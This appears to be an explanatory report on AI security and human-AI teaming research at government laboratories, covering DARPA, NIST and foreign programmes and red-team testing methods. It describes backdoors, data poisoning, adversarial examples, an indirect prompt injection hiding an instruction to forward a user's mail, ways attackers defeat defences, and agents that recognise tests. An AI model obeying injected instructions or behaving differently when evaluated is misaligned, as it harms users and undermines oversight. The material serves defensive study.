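# Research on AI security and human-AI teaming at national laboratories

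## What national laboratories do and what the two research fields cover

National laboratories are research institutions that a government owns or funds over the long term for public missions such as defence, energy and measurement. Some now study both the security of artificial intelligence (AI) and human-AI teaming. AI security is the protection of AI systems against people who try to make them fail, leak information or serve an attacker. Research on human-AI teaming is about how well people and AI systems perform when they depend on each other to finish a task. AI security comes mostly from computer science, and human-AI teaming mostly from psychology.

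Both fields appear in one sentence of the *Final Report* that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body set up by the US Congress, published in March 2021. The commissioners wanted government AI to be "robust and reliable", so they asked for research money for AI security and for a sustained initiative on human-AI teaming, "led by the national research labs". In the fuller chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the laboratory initiative covers only teaming, and for AI security the commissioners asked only for more federal research money.

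### The institutions

The US Department of Energy has the largest national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. Others do mostly civilian science but also do security work. The government usually owns the site and hires a contractor to run it. For example, UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee, which opened a centre for AI security research in 2023.

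Each military service laboratory belongs to one armed service and works on that service's problems. The Air Force Research Laboratory is the most relevant here because its 711th Human Performance Wing studies people at work. ORISE, an institute that places researchers in federal laboratories, describes one of the wing's teams in Ohio, where machine-learning experts, human-factors specialists and cognitive psychologists are trying to transfer human expertise to AI agents.

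A standards laboratory develops measurements and tests for others to use. The American one is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance on AI is voluntary. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests commercial models.

Contract research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, are non-profit or university organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements. Most of the energy laboratories have the same legal status, so the categories overlap.

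Research agencies such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and its counterpart for the intelligence services, IARPA, do no research of their own. They choose a problem, specify what a solution must achieve, and pay "performers" (universities, companies or laboratories under contract) to attempt it. In DARPA's *AI Forge*, for instance, university teams compete to work on problems that agencies and AI companies chose at a workshop in January 2026. Agencies often pay a laboratory or a contract centre to test what the performers build, so a laboratory in a programme may build the technology or test it.

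Other countries divide the work differently. Britain has the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and a separate AI Security Institute that examines advanced models.

### AI security, by point of attack

The standard vocabulary comes from NIST. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts known attacks by the attacker's aims, access and knowledge, and by when in a system's life the attack happens. The contributors came from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the British institute. In their scheme, an attack on any AI system may aim to make it unavailable, make it give wrong answers, or extract private information from it. For systems that generate text or images, they add a fourth aim, getting around the owner's restrictions on use.

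For a newcomer the easiest way in is to ask where the attacker gets a grip.

**Training data.** Most AI systems learn from examples, and an attacker can change what a system learns by slipping in examples of their own, which is called data poisoning. For example, someone who knows that a spam filter learns from incoming mail can send it junk messages full of ordinary business words until it starts to throw away real mail. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning of spam filters to 2008, and a similar attack on software that detects computer worms to 2006. Large models give attackers more opportunities because developers collect their training text from public websites that strangers can edit.

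A model's **weights** are the numbers it has learned, and anyone who can alter them can plant a trojan, or backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose a company downloads a free face-recognition model for its front door. The model works well on every test the company runs, but it also admits anyone wearing a certain pair of yellow glasses. An attacker can also plant this kind of backdoor by poisoning the training data, but then needs access both to the training set, to teach the trigger, and to the door, to show it.

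**Input attacks** change the data a model receives, not the model itself. An input altered on purpose to cause an error is called an adversarial example. In an example ORNL uses, a few strips of black tape on a stop sign can keep a car's vision system from detecting it. With chatbots, the altered input is a prompt worded to get around the model's restrictions.

Attacks of this kind also happen outside laboratories, where they tend to be cruder. The identity-checking service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, many with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. In another case that Vassilev and colleagues recount, researchers went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The criminals had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none seemed to have used the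 mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. An owner can therefore learn more from laboratory attacks about what a capable enemy could do than about what ordinary fraudsters are doing now.

Many language models can now read web pages, search files and send messages. A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in the material, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection. For example, a web page might contain an instruction in white text to forward the user's mail, and an assistant asked to summarise the page might follow it.

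**The surrounding computers.** An intruder with a stolen password can copy a model's weights off a server without knowing anything about machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues leave such break-ins to ordinary cybersecurity, which is a sensible way to keep their taxonomy short. But a model's owner can't treat the two problems separately, because a thief who has the weights can work out adversarial examples at leisure, with full knowledge of the model. The theft turns a "black-box" attacker, who can only send queries and look at the answers, into a "white-box" one.

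Researchers often test against the white-box attacker because that is the worst case. They have to rely on testing because the machine-learning methods in common use have no proof of security, whereas some cryptographic methods are proven secure under stated conditions. Designers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work, but those defences have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that got past 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that broke 13 published defences by tailoring an attack to each.

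### Robustness and reliability

Official documents often pair "robust" with "reliable", but the two words mean different things. An image classifier that correctly labels 95% of ordinary pictures but only 40% of pictures altered by an attacker is reliable in normal use but not robust to attack.

Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance under attack or in conditions unlike those it was trained on. This classifier loses 55 percentage points, so it is not robust. Reliability is how consistently a system does what it should over repeated use in its intended conditions, so a single score of 95% isn't enough to establish it. If the classifier scores about 95% every day for a year, it is reliable but still not robust. Daily scores that vary between 99% and 80% for no visible reason would make it unreliable, whatever the average.

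In normal use, nobody chooses which 50 pictures in 1,000 the system gets wrong, and many may be blurred ones that nobody cares about. An attacker targets a picture that matters. A buyer who sees only the 95% accuracy figure can estimate how often the system will fail by accident, but not how easily someone could make it fail on purpose.

The 40% also belongs to one particular attack, and a more skilful attacker might push it down to 10%. A robustness score is therefore best read as an upper limit, and a high one may mean only that the testers didn't try very hard. One of the better defences is adversarial training, in which developers add attacked pictures with their correct labels to the training set. This usually reduces accuracy on clean pictures somewhat, so a laboratory that raises the 40% may see the 95% fall.

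### Human-AI teams

The science of teams grew partly out of military research. Psychologists studied military teams in the field in the 1950s and 1960s, and others studied the crews of nuclear submarines and Antarctic stations. By the mid-1990s some researchers were writing about AI as a possible teammate for a human operator. The National Academies, private bodies that advise the US government on science, published the fullest official account of the subject, *Human-AI Teaming*, in 2022. Eleven specialists led by the engineer Mica Endsley wrote it for the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing.

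The committee adopted a definition in which a human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. Because the definition emphasizes coordination, the committee counted a soldier's map or helmet as a tool, since neither has a role of its own or adjusts to what the soldier does next. It also excluded groups of people who each report separately to an officer and get separate orders back. To be a team member, an AI system has to take on a role, depend on the others as they depend on it, and act with some independence.

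The National Academies committee describes an experiment with remotely piloted aircraft that shows what the definition requires. A software agent filled one of the crew's three seats and could talk to its human colleagues in simplified English. But it did not anticipate what information they would need, so they had to keep asking for it and processed their targets late. The people also began to copy the agent's habits, until coordination broke down across the whole crew.

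Some researchers think the word "team" is a mistake. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that it overstates what designers can deliver and will mislead users. He prefers "supertools" or "active appliances", which make clear that the person is in charge. The National Academies committee conceded that the AI systems of the time fell well short of being good teammates. It kept the word, reasoning that soldiers have long worked in teams with dogs and other animals without treating them as equals, and it held that a human should generally have authority over the AI.

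The two sides are closer than they appear. The committee expected a human-AI team to outperform a person or an AI system working alone only if the people in it can predict what the AI will do, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. Shneiderman could accept all of these conditions. The choice of word still affects research, because an experimenter who thinks of the AI as a tool will measure how well one user performs with it and could miss the kind of failure that the aircraft crew suffered.

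The committee set out 57 research objectives, some of them for 10 to 15 years ahead. Many are based on a finding from three decades of research that people are poor at monitoring complex automation. The National Academies report describes the worst of this problem with Endsley's term "automation conundrum", which means that the more reliable and robust the automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to notice trouble and take over. Making AI more dependable can therefore make people less effective as a safeguard when it fails.

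### Trust, over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior, and the two don't always match. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) cites a survey in which 82% of Americans were at least as wary of AI as excited about it, at a time when more people than ever were using it regularly.

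Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is, so that people accept its good advice and reject its bad advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. The NSCAI commissioners noted that people are prone to both, depending on the context.

Calibrating trust in an AI adviser is hard because users need to tell which answers are wrong, and a general impression of the system doesn't give them that. Suppose an adviser is right in 80 cases out of 100. A user who accepts all of its advice makes 20 errors of over-reliance. A second user, who has heard about the 80% accuracy, accepts 80 pieces of advice chosen at random. On average, this user accepts 16 of the 20 wrong answers and rejects 16 of the 80 right ones. That makes 32 mistakes about when to rely on the adviser, even though the user's overall level of trust matches its accuracy.

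Well-calibrated trust does not always produce better results either. The National Academies committee pointed to conflicting studies, some of which found no improvement. One explanation is that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, because a user who rejects the machine's wrong answer then replaces it with a wrong answer of their own.

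### Why a government might do this work itself

People who favour government research on these subjects offer several reasons, and many of them work for bodies that would receive the money. One reason is that the laboratories can use secret information. A company cannot test a model against a classified weapon design or a real enemy's methods if it is not allowed to see them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found that the private sector lacks national security expertise. But it wrote in the same passage that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI and that the government is trying to catch up, so the laboratories need more than access to secrets.

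Equipment is another reason. ORNL has Frontier, the first computer to pass a billion billion calculations a second, and its researchers use it to train AI models. A university department could not afford a machine like this. Computing power is a weaker reason to do the work at a laboratory rather than at a big AI company, because those companies have built very large clusters of their own. The weapons laboratories and the armed forces also have remote sites where they can set off explosives, handle nuclear material or crash a drone, and trials of AI in physical systems may need such places. The NSCAI commissioners wanted the Pentagon to update its test ranges for AI or build new ones.

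DARPA believes private industry neglects some problems raised by military uses of AI, such as strict certification and secure links to old equipment, because they have no immediate commercial payoff. If that is right, it is a good argument for public money, but it leaves open who should do the research. In this case, DARPA turned to universities.

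## Which programmes exist and how they are organised

DARPA, IARPA, the Energy Department, the armed services and NIST each fund part of American research on AI security and human-AI teaming, and each chooses its own problems. Some of the money is part of broader AI programmes. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* reports that the agency has spent more than $2 billion since 2018 on a campaign called AI Next, but the campaign covered AI techniques of all kinds, so the total doesn't show how much went to security or teaming. A later initiative, AI Forward, focuses on whether AI systems are trustworthy.

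In 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", a new name for the same technology. Some official names changed as a result. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) uses internal documents to describe how NASA hurried to comply with the order.

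The table lists the main programmes in order of starting date, American ones first. A dash means that the row gives no total.

| Body | Programme | Start | Budget | What it studies | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | AI Next | 2018 | Over $2 billion | AI for national security in general | Succeeded by AI Forward |
| DARPA | GARD | 2019 | – | Defences against adversarial examples and poisoning | Finished |
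| IARPA | TrojAI | 2019 | – | Ways to find backdoors in models | Finished |
| DARPA | ASIST | 2019 | – | AI that can work out what human teammates know and need | Finished |
| ORNL | Centre for AI security research | 2023 | – | Attacks on AI systems and defences | Running |
| NIST | CAISSI | 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | $10 million a year | Abilities and weaknesses of commercial models | Running |
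| NIST and other agencies | TRAINS Taskforce | 2024 | – | National security risks of commercial models | Unclear |
| DARPA | SABER | 2025 | – | Attack testing of military AI | Running |
| US Air Force | DASH | 2025 | – | Military decisions made with AI advice in simulated missions | Trials held from 2025 |
| Department of Energy | Genesis Mission | November 2025 | $293 million in its main funding call | AI for faster science | Running |
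| DARPA, NSF and CAISSI | AI Forge | June 2026 | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first round | Understanding, controlling and securing AI | First round closed, second in preparation |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | 2023 | About $80 million a year | Dangerous abilities and safeguards of advanced models | Running |
| United Kingdom | Laboratory for AI Security Research | 2024 | £8.22 million at launch | AI in cyberattacks, and attacks on AI | Running |
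| Japan | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | – | Test methods and guidance | Running |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | S$50 million for its host centre | Testing and trustworthy AI | Running |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Risks of advanced AI | Running |
| France | INESIA | 2025 | – | Evaluation and security of AI | Running |
| China | AI Safety and Development Association | 2025 | – | Safety research by member institutions | Running |
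| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Announced 2025 | A$29.9 million | Testing and advice to government | Due to open in early 2026 |

### The usual arrangement

A DARPA or IARPA programme usually starts when a programme manager picks a problem and writes a public call for proposals. The call sets out what a solution must do, how the agency will measure success and how long the work may take. For example, a manager worried about backdoors might ask for software that can examine 1,000 models and pick out the ones someone has tampered with.

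Universities, companies and laboratories submit proposals, and the agency funds several teams to work on the same problem at once, often with competing methods. It can drop a team whose method falls behind and keep the others, which makes it easier to fund a risky idea.

Many calls have separate parts for building methods and for evaluating them, and a national laboratory often does the evaluation. In TrojAI, for instance, NIST tested the funded teams' backdoor detectors. Developers who can see the test data tend to tune their method to it, sometimes unintentionally. In a sealed test, they submit their software and the evaluator runs it on data they never see. This takes money and time because the evaluator has to build a large collection of test cases and keep it secret.

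The last step is to find a user. DARPA does not run military or intelligence operations, so even a method that passes every test needs a military command or intelligence service willing to pay for and maintain it. DARPA asks about this early. In its request for information *AI Forge Program* (2026), it asked universities for evidence that their earlier work had reached users, for instance through licensed inventions or inclusion in a "program of record", a purchase with its own line in the defence budget.

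### AI Forge

AI Forge departs from this pattern. The Trump administration asked for it in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls for a technology programme led by DARPA with the standards centre and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities. In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, so the eventual users helped to choose the problems instead of waiting for the results.

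On 1 June, DARPA and NSF published the resulting list of 15 research challenges in three areas and promised to revise it every six months.

The AI interpretability area aims to make a model's behaviour understandable to people. Existing methods mostly show that some feature of the input correlated with a decision. DARPA wants methods that identify the internal mechanism that caused the decision, so that an operator can predict what the model will do under stress. Another challenge is to find, without looking inside the model, the origin of a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions. Researchers are also to work out how to trace the plans, tools and memory of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A further problem is how to judge scientific results from an AI system with more knowledge than the experts checking it.

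The remaining interpretability challenge is to automate explanations, because specialists cannot analyse every model by hand. DARPA warns that an automatic explainer may produce fluent accounts that do not match what the model did, and that people may then trust the model too much. This concern about over-reliance is one of the few places where the agenda comes close to research on human-AI teaming. None of the 15 challenges is mainly about how well people and AI systems perform together.

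AI control means getting a system to do reliably what people intend. Under DARPA's agenda, a model should detect when its output is uncertain and stop to request guidance if the stakes are high. The agenda also covers provenance, a verifiable record of where each part of a system came from and what has changed since the last version. Such records get harder to keep when AI agents write some of the code and training data. DARPA also wants better sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. Checking every action in advance would make an agent too slow to be useful, so one proposal is to require prior approval only for high-stakes actions and check the rest afterwards or by sampling.

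An agent can still go wrong inside a sandbox, so another challenge is to correct it while it runs, for example by taking away one of its tools. For the last control challenge, DARPA wants evaluations whose results predict behaviour in real use, because capable agents can learn that they are in a test.

The third area, adversarial robustness, is AI security in the narrow sense. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee clean training data for a model that learns from the internet, and notes that a tiny, constant number of manipulated files can plant a backdoor. It therefore asks for ways to limit the damage from undetected poisoned data. It also wants defences that can adjust to an attacker who learns from each attempt, including an AI attacker that sends thousands of probes a second. Finally, it wants groups of agents that can keep working after an enemy has taken over one of them.

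A more contentious challenge is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data in the field. An enemy can slowly corrupt the model by feeding it misleading data. Freezing the model before use and retraining it at intervals would be more cautious, but DARPA argues that this is often too slow in war. It considers the benefits of continual learning greater than the risks and asks researchers to reduce those risks. The final challenge is to measure robustness well enough for an official to rely on the results when certifying a system.

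Some of these goals are very ambitious. DARPA, for example, wants multi-agent systems that are "architecturally incapable" of being manipulated into catastrophic failure. Earlier defences have a poor record, so a one-year project is more likely to produce a partial defence or a better way to measure defences.

### How AI Forge spends its money

The non-profit Riverside Research administers the programme, and the company GovSignals runs its online platform. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a university may submit one proposal per round, on one challenge, with a summary of at most five pages. A governing council picks some of the teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning team, which works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council.

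Under the AI Forge outline, the council that selects a project also receives the demonstration, and no separate laboratory runs a sealed test. CAISSI, one of the sponsors, could provide such a test. Without it, AI Forge will produce weaker evidence than a programme such as TrojAI did, because a team can choose a demonstration that suits its method.

National laboratories and contract research centres cannot take part, even as subcontractors. The NSCAI commissioners wanted almost the reverse for human-AI teaming, with the laboratories leading. In NSF's announcement, Matthew Marge, DARPA's manager for the programme, said it pairs universities with companies because companies have the large models and computers, universities do deep research and train the next generation, and neither can easily do this work alone. This is a reasonable argument for including universities, but it doesn't explain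 why a laboratory with its own supercomputer and security researchers can't join a university's team.

The work also has to qualify as fundamental research, and DARPA wants the teams to share their software under open licences. Outsiders can then try to break a new defence before anyone depends on it, but attackers can study the same code. The rules also leave the laboratories little room to use their special advantage, access to secrets. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. Other foreign researchers can join with approval.

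DARPA tells the companies that AI Forge will help them gain credibility in national security and "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. It also planned to let company representatives in the forum see the universities' responses to its request for information. The companies' advice is valuable because they know these models best. But they may have to pass the tests that come out of this research, which gives them an interest in what the tests measure.

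The funding is small by AI industry standards. DARPA's request for information in June described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more and "several" awards a year. The first round then capped each project at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads but not computing. Six awards at the cap would total $9 million.

Universities were still keen, and DARPA had received nearly 130 responses by the summer. GovSignals' page on the programme listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* describes the first round as closed but names no winners. The public record of what AI Forge has funded since June therefore consists only of a call for proposals and a set of rules.

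By October the organisers had rewritten the agenda. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges in four areas in the new version. The new area, AI assurance, covers evidence that a system still deserves trust as conditions change. The problem of checking science that exceeds human expertise has moved there. Control now includes a challenge on AI systems that do research and run experiments on their own. Adversarial robustness now has two challenges instead of five, one about enemies who adapt and one about keeping AI secure and available through an attack. Poisoned training data no longer has its own heading.

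Revising the agenda often makes sense in a field that moves this fast, but it is awkward for year-long projects. A team from the first round will probably see at least two new agendas before it finishes, and could deliver a good answer to a question that the sponsors have since dropped or merged with another. The usual DARPA programme has the opposite weakness, since it may spend years on a problem chosen when the technology was different.

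### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISSI, the AI Forge partner inside NIST, has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In June 2025, NIST announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2025). It received its present name under the "super intelligence" order.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main contact in the government for testing commercial systems. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security, and looks for weaknesses and backdoors in the AI systems of foreign adversaries. It concentrates on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also helps write guidelines and voluntary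 standards.

CAISI has two other duties that fit less well with testing: protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and working with NIST staff for US dominance of international standards. A body that promotes an industry abroad may find it awkward to publish bad news about that industry's products. The agreements with companies are also voluntary, so a company that dislikes its results can decline to cooperate next time.

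The centre has little money for this work. Garance Burke of the Associated Press put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). It has also struggled to keep a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired them within days, and the replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

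Control of the centre may be moving as well. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the same report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

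Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings to please AI companies. Supporters reply that a centre closer to the president would have more influence and might get more money. Both could be right, since an agency can gain influence over policy while losing some of its freedom to publish. The best evidence that the centre was still free to publish would be a critical assessment of a major American model, released in full under the new arrangement.

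The Associated Press reported in November that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking in August why it no longer released reports on how safely certain systems performed. On 24 November, however, the centre asked for public comment on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability that a person gains from using an AI system, for example in planning an attack. Comments are open until 22 February 2027. NIST has also announced practices for handling incidents while developers train and test models.

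The centre's website also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. So CAISSI still publishes advice on how to test, and it has published at least one recent report on a foreign model. But it does not regularly publish results on American models, which a buyer or a member of Congress would most want to see.

### The Genesis Mission

The national laboratories' largest current AI effort, the Genesis Mission, aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. President Trump launched it in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025) describes a platform that will connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific data, and lists more than $800 million in commitments from partners.

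The Department of Energy chose its first 278 Genesis Mission projects in July 2026, from a call worth $293 million. The figures come from its announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. Sixteen national laboratories take part in some way. The largest project will spend $60 million over three years on using AI to build and run nuclear plants, an average of $20 million a year, which is twice CAISSI's whole allocation.

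In October the Department of Energy added 12 larger awards worth $159 million in total and six smaller ones, bringing the first year's total to 297 awards. Its announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), describes the larger projects, the first nine of which concern fusion, RNA, particle physics, geothermal energy, rare-earth extraction, enzymes, rugged microchips, particle accelerators and quantum computing.

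None of these nine descriptions is about attacks on AI or about how well scientists work with it. They are a small sample of the 297, and a project on microchips or accelerators may well include some security work that a two-line description leaves out. But the July awards share the purpose of developing and demonstrating scientific workflows that use AI. The mission's aims include national security as a field in which AI should speed up discovery. It would be a mistake to count the Genesis budget as spending on AI security, even though much of it goes to laboratories that could do such research.

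Some Genesis projects will nevertheless create problems for both AI security and human-AI teaming. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads one in which AI is to design particle accelerators and run them autonomously. Control-room staff will then be monitoring complex automation, which the National Academies committee found people do badly. Dille (2026), in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*, reported in December that the department was already using AI agents across its laboratories and working towards a broader network. An attacker who hid instructions in the material those agents read could interfere with the laboratories' work.

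NIST also takes part in Genesis. NIST (2026) announced in August that it would carry out two of its efforts through its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure. Infrastructure is a natural place to study failures and attacks because an error in a power grid or water system can hurt people who never chose to use AI.

Reports in 2026 alleged that the office of Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and head of the Genesis Mission, was diverting research funds to the mission. Gil disputed this in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, written for the American Institute of Physics. Zhang also raised concerns about the rest of the department's science budget.

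The award totals cannot settle the argument because they don't show what the money would otherwise have paid for. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as diversion. Suppose an office has $100 million for materials science and gives $20 million of it to Genesis projects that use AI to find new materials. A physicist who loses a grant would say that the office diverted $20 million. An official could answer that the office still spends $100 million on materials science. To decide between them, an outsider would need each office's budget before and after Genesis began, with the Genesis awards marked, and a list of the projects that lost money.

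### Programmes outside the United States

Britain has put more of its effort into a single testing body. The government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the science and technology ministry and employs its own researchers to test advanced models. The Associated Press comparison with CAISI implies that the institute's budget is about $80 million a year.

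The Laboratory for AI Security Research is newer and much smaller. British ministers announced it in November 2024 with £8.22 million of government money and invited companies to add more. It is a partnership of existing institutions, including the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. It studies both the use of AI in cyberattacks and attacks on AI itself. Dstl works for the armed forces and studies how people and machines operate together and how to protect military AI, but secrecy limits what outsiders can learn about its results.

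Canada opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Its abbreviation, CAISI, was also the American centre's until 2026, so older documents are easy to confuse. In one of the institute's two research streams, CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, funds questions that academics propose. In the other, the National Research Council, the government's main civilian laboratory, works on the government's priorities. AI Forge has no equivalent to this arrangement, which gives the national laboratory a definite role without making every academic follow the government's agenda.

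France set up INESIA, its national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, in January 2025 by linking existing bodies rather than creating a new laboratory. Its members include the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing institute Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE. This approach is cheap and quick to set up, but the members keep their own budgets and duties, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much extra research the institute has produced.

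Japan opened an AI Safety Institute within a government information technology agency in February 2024. The institute has published guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems. Singapore designated an existing university centre as its AI safety institute the same year: the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which had S$50 million in funding. Australia announced its institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding, and planned to open it in early 2026.

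China's closest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in February 2025. This network of universities, laboratories and policy institutes, several of them state-backed, represents China in discussions with foreign safety institutes. Its members publish research on AI safety, but it is difficult to tell from their papers which work the state requested or funded. There is even less public evidence about China's military laboratories. Public evidence on human-AI teaming is also limited outside China, because in most of these countries defence laboratories do that research, while the civilian institutes concentrate on testing models and writing guidance.

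## How laboratories attack AI systems to find their weaknesses

A red team is a group with permission to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses. National laboratories, universities and defence contractors all use red teams to test AI systems. In a thorough assessment at any of them, the team attacks the system, measures the damage, adds a defence and attacks again.

### The attack-and-defend cycle

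The team starts by writing a threat model, which describes what an imaginary attacker knows, wants and can do. For example, a laboratory might test a camera system that identifies vehicles at the gate of a military base. An attacker who has stolen the model can calculate how every pixel affects its answer, while one who drives up in a painted van learns only whether the barrier opens. The attacker's aim matters too, because it is usually easier to make a model give some wrong answer than a particular one, such as "ambulance". The team also limits the attack, and might require that a guard looking at the same picture would notice nothing odd, or that the altered area fit on a bumper. Without such limits the result means little, since almost any system fails against an attacker who can do anything.

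The team then picks attacks that such a person could carry out. If the attacker has the model, testers usually calculate which small changes to the input would increase the model's error most, make them, and repeat within the agreed limit. An attacker without the model can try many inputs and learn from the answers, or develop an attack on a similar model that may also work on the target. Testers normally use several methods, because a model that resists one may be weak against another. They run these attacks on inputs whose correct answers they already know.

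To measure the damage, let N be the number of test inputs, C the number that the model gets right before the attack, and F the number of those that the attack turns into errors. Then:

accuracy under attack = (C − F) / N

attack success rate = F / C

For example, if a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack flips 400 of those to a wrong label, the classifier still gets 550 right, so its accuracy under attack is 55%. The attack success rate is 400/950, or about 42%. The 50 images that the classifier got wrong before the attack lower its accuracy but don't count in the attack success rate.

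Both figures are useful. A weaker classifier might label only 600 images correctly and then mislabel 60 of those under attack. The attack success rate would be just 10%, which looks much better than 42%, but accuracy under attack would be 54%, slightly worse than the stronger classifier's.

Definitions of the success rate also vary. *Lantern* (Young, Brogan and colleagues, 2025), an article by researchers at Oak Ridge, defines it as the percentage of all attacked images that the model gets wrong. If the 50 original errors stay wrong, this definition raises the attack's success rate against the stronger classifier from 42% to 45%. An attack that had no effect on the weaker classifier would still score 40%. Comparing published rates therefore requires checking what the researchers divided by.

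The team then adds a defence, such as a filter that smooths each image before it reaches the model, and runs the attack again. Suppose the attack now flips only 50 images, raising accuracy under attack from 55% to 90%. This result may overstate the protection, because the attack was designed for the model without the filter. The testers should therefore get a full description of the filter and a chance to design a new attack around it. If the new attack flips 380 images, accuracy under attack is 57%, and the defence has gained two percentage points instead of 35.

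Many published defences have failed against attacks tailored to them, including 13 that one team broke. Some defences make a model's errors harder to find without removing them. The usual attack relies on a signal showing which pixel changes help fool the model, and a defence can scramble that signal by rounding off pixel values or adding random noise. An attacker who knows about the noise can recover the signal by averaging over many tries. Another problem is that inventors often test their own defences and have little reason to spend months trying to break them.

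Testers assume that the attacker knows about the defence because it can stay in service for years, and in that time an enemy could read the paper that describes it, steal the software or work it out by probing. This assumption can be too harsh for a system that outsiders rarely get near, so a good assessment gives results for several levels of attacker knowledge. It should also state how much effort the attackers made, because testing usually ends when the team runs out of ideas, time or money.

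### GARD and its shared test software

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme aimed to develop a new generation of more robust defences for AI models. At its launch, DARPA (2019) noted that existing defences protected models against specific attacks that designers had defined in advance. The programme page, DARPA's *GARD*, adds that new attacks needed less and less knowledge of the target while becoming stronger against countermeasures.

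DARPA's GARD programme needed a fair way to compare defences, which is impossible if every team tests its own defence with its own attacks. In December 2021, DARPA (2021) described a shared testbed called Armory, in which researchers could run their defences against known attacks, change the scenario and see whether the results held. Armory takes its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that researchers had started outside GARD and that the programme helped to develop. The toolbox covers altered inputs, poisoned training data and attacks that copy a model or extract private information from it.

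MITRE supplied data and scenarios for the testbed, according to ExecutiveGov (2021). GARD teams also used a public collection of images of adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that confuse a model when they appear on camera. The images came from real scenes, so they tested the attack more rigorously than a pattern pasted into a digital file.

GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, said the tools should help researchers avoid "common mistakes that detract from their defense's robustness", which suggests that the evaluators kept seeing the same errors. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that techniques for defending trained models were "brand new" (*DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*).

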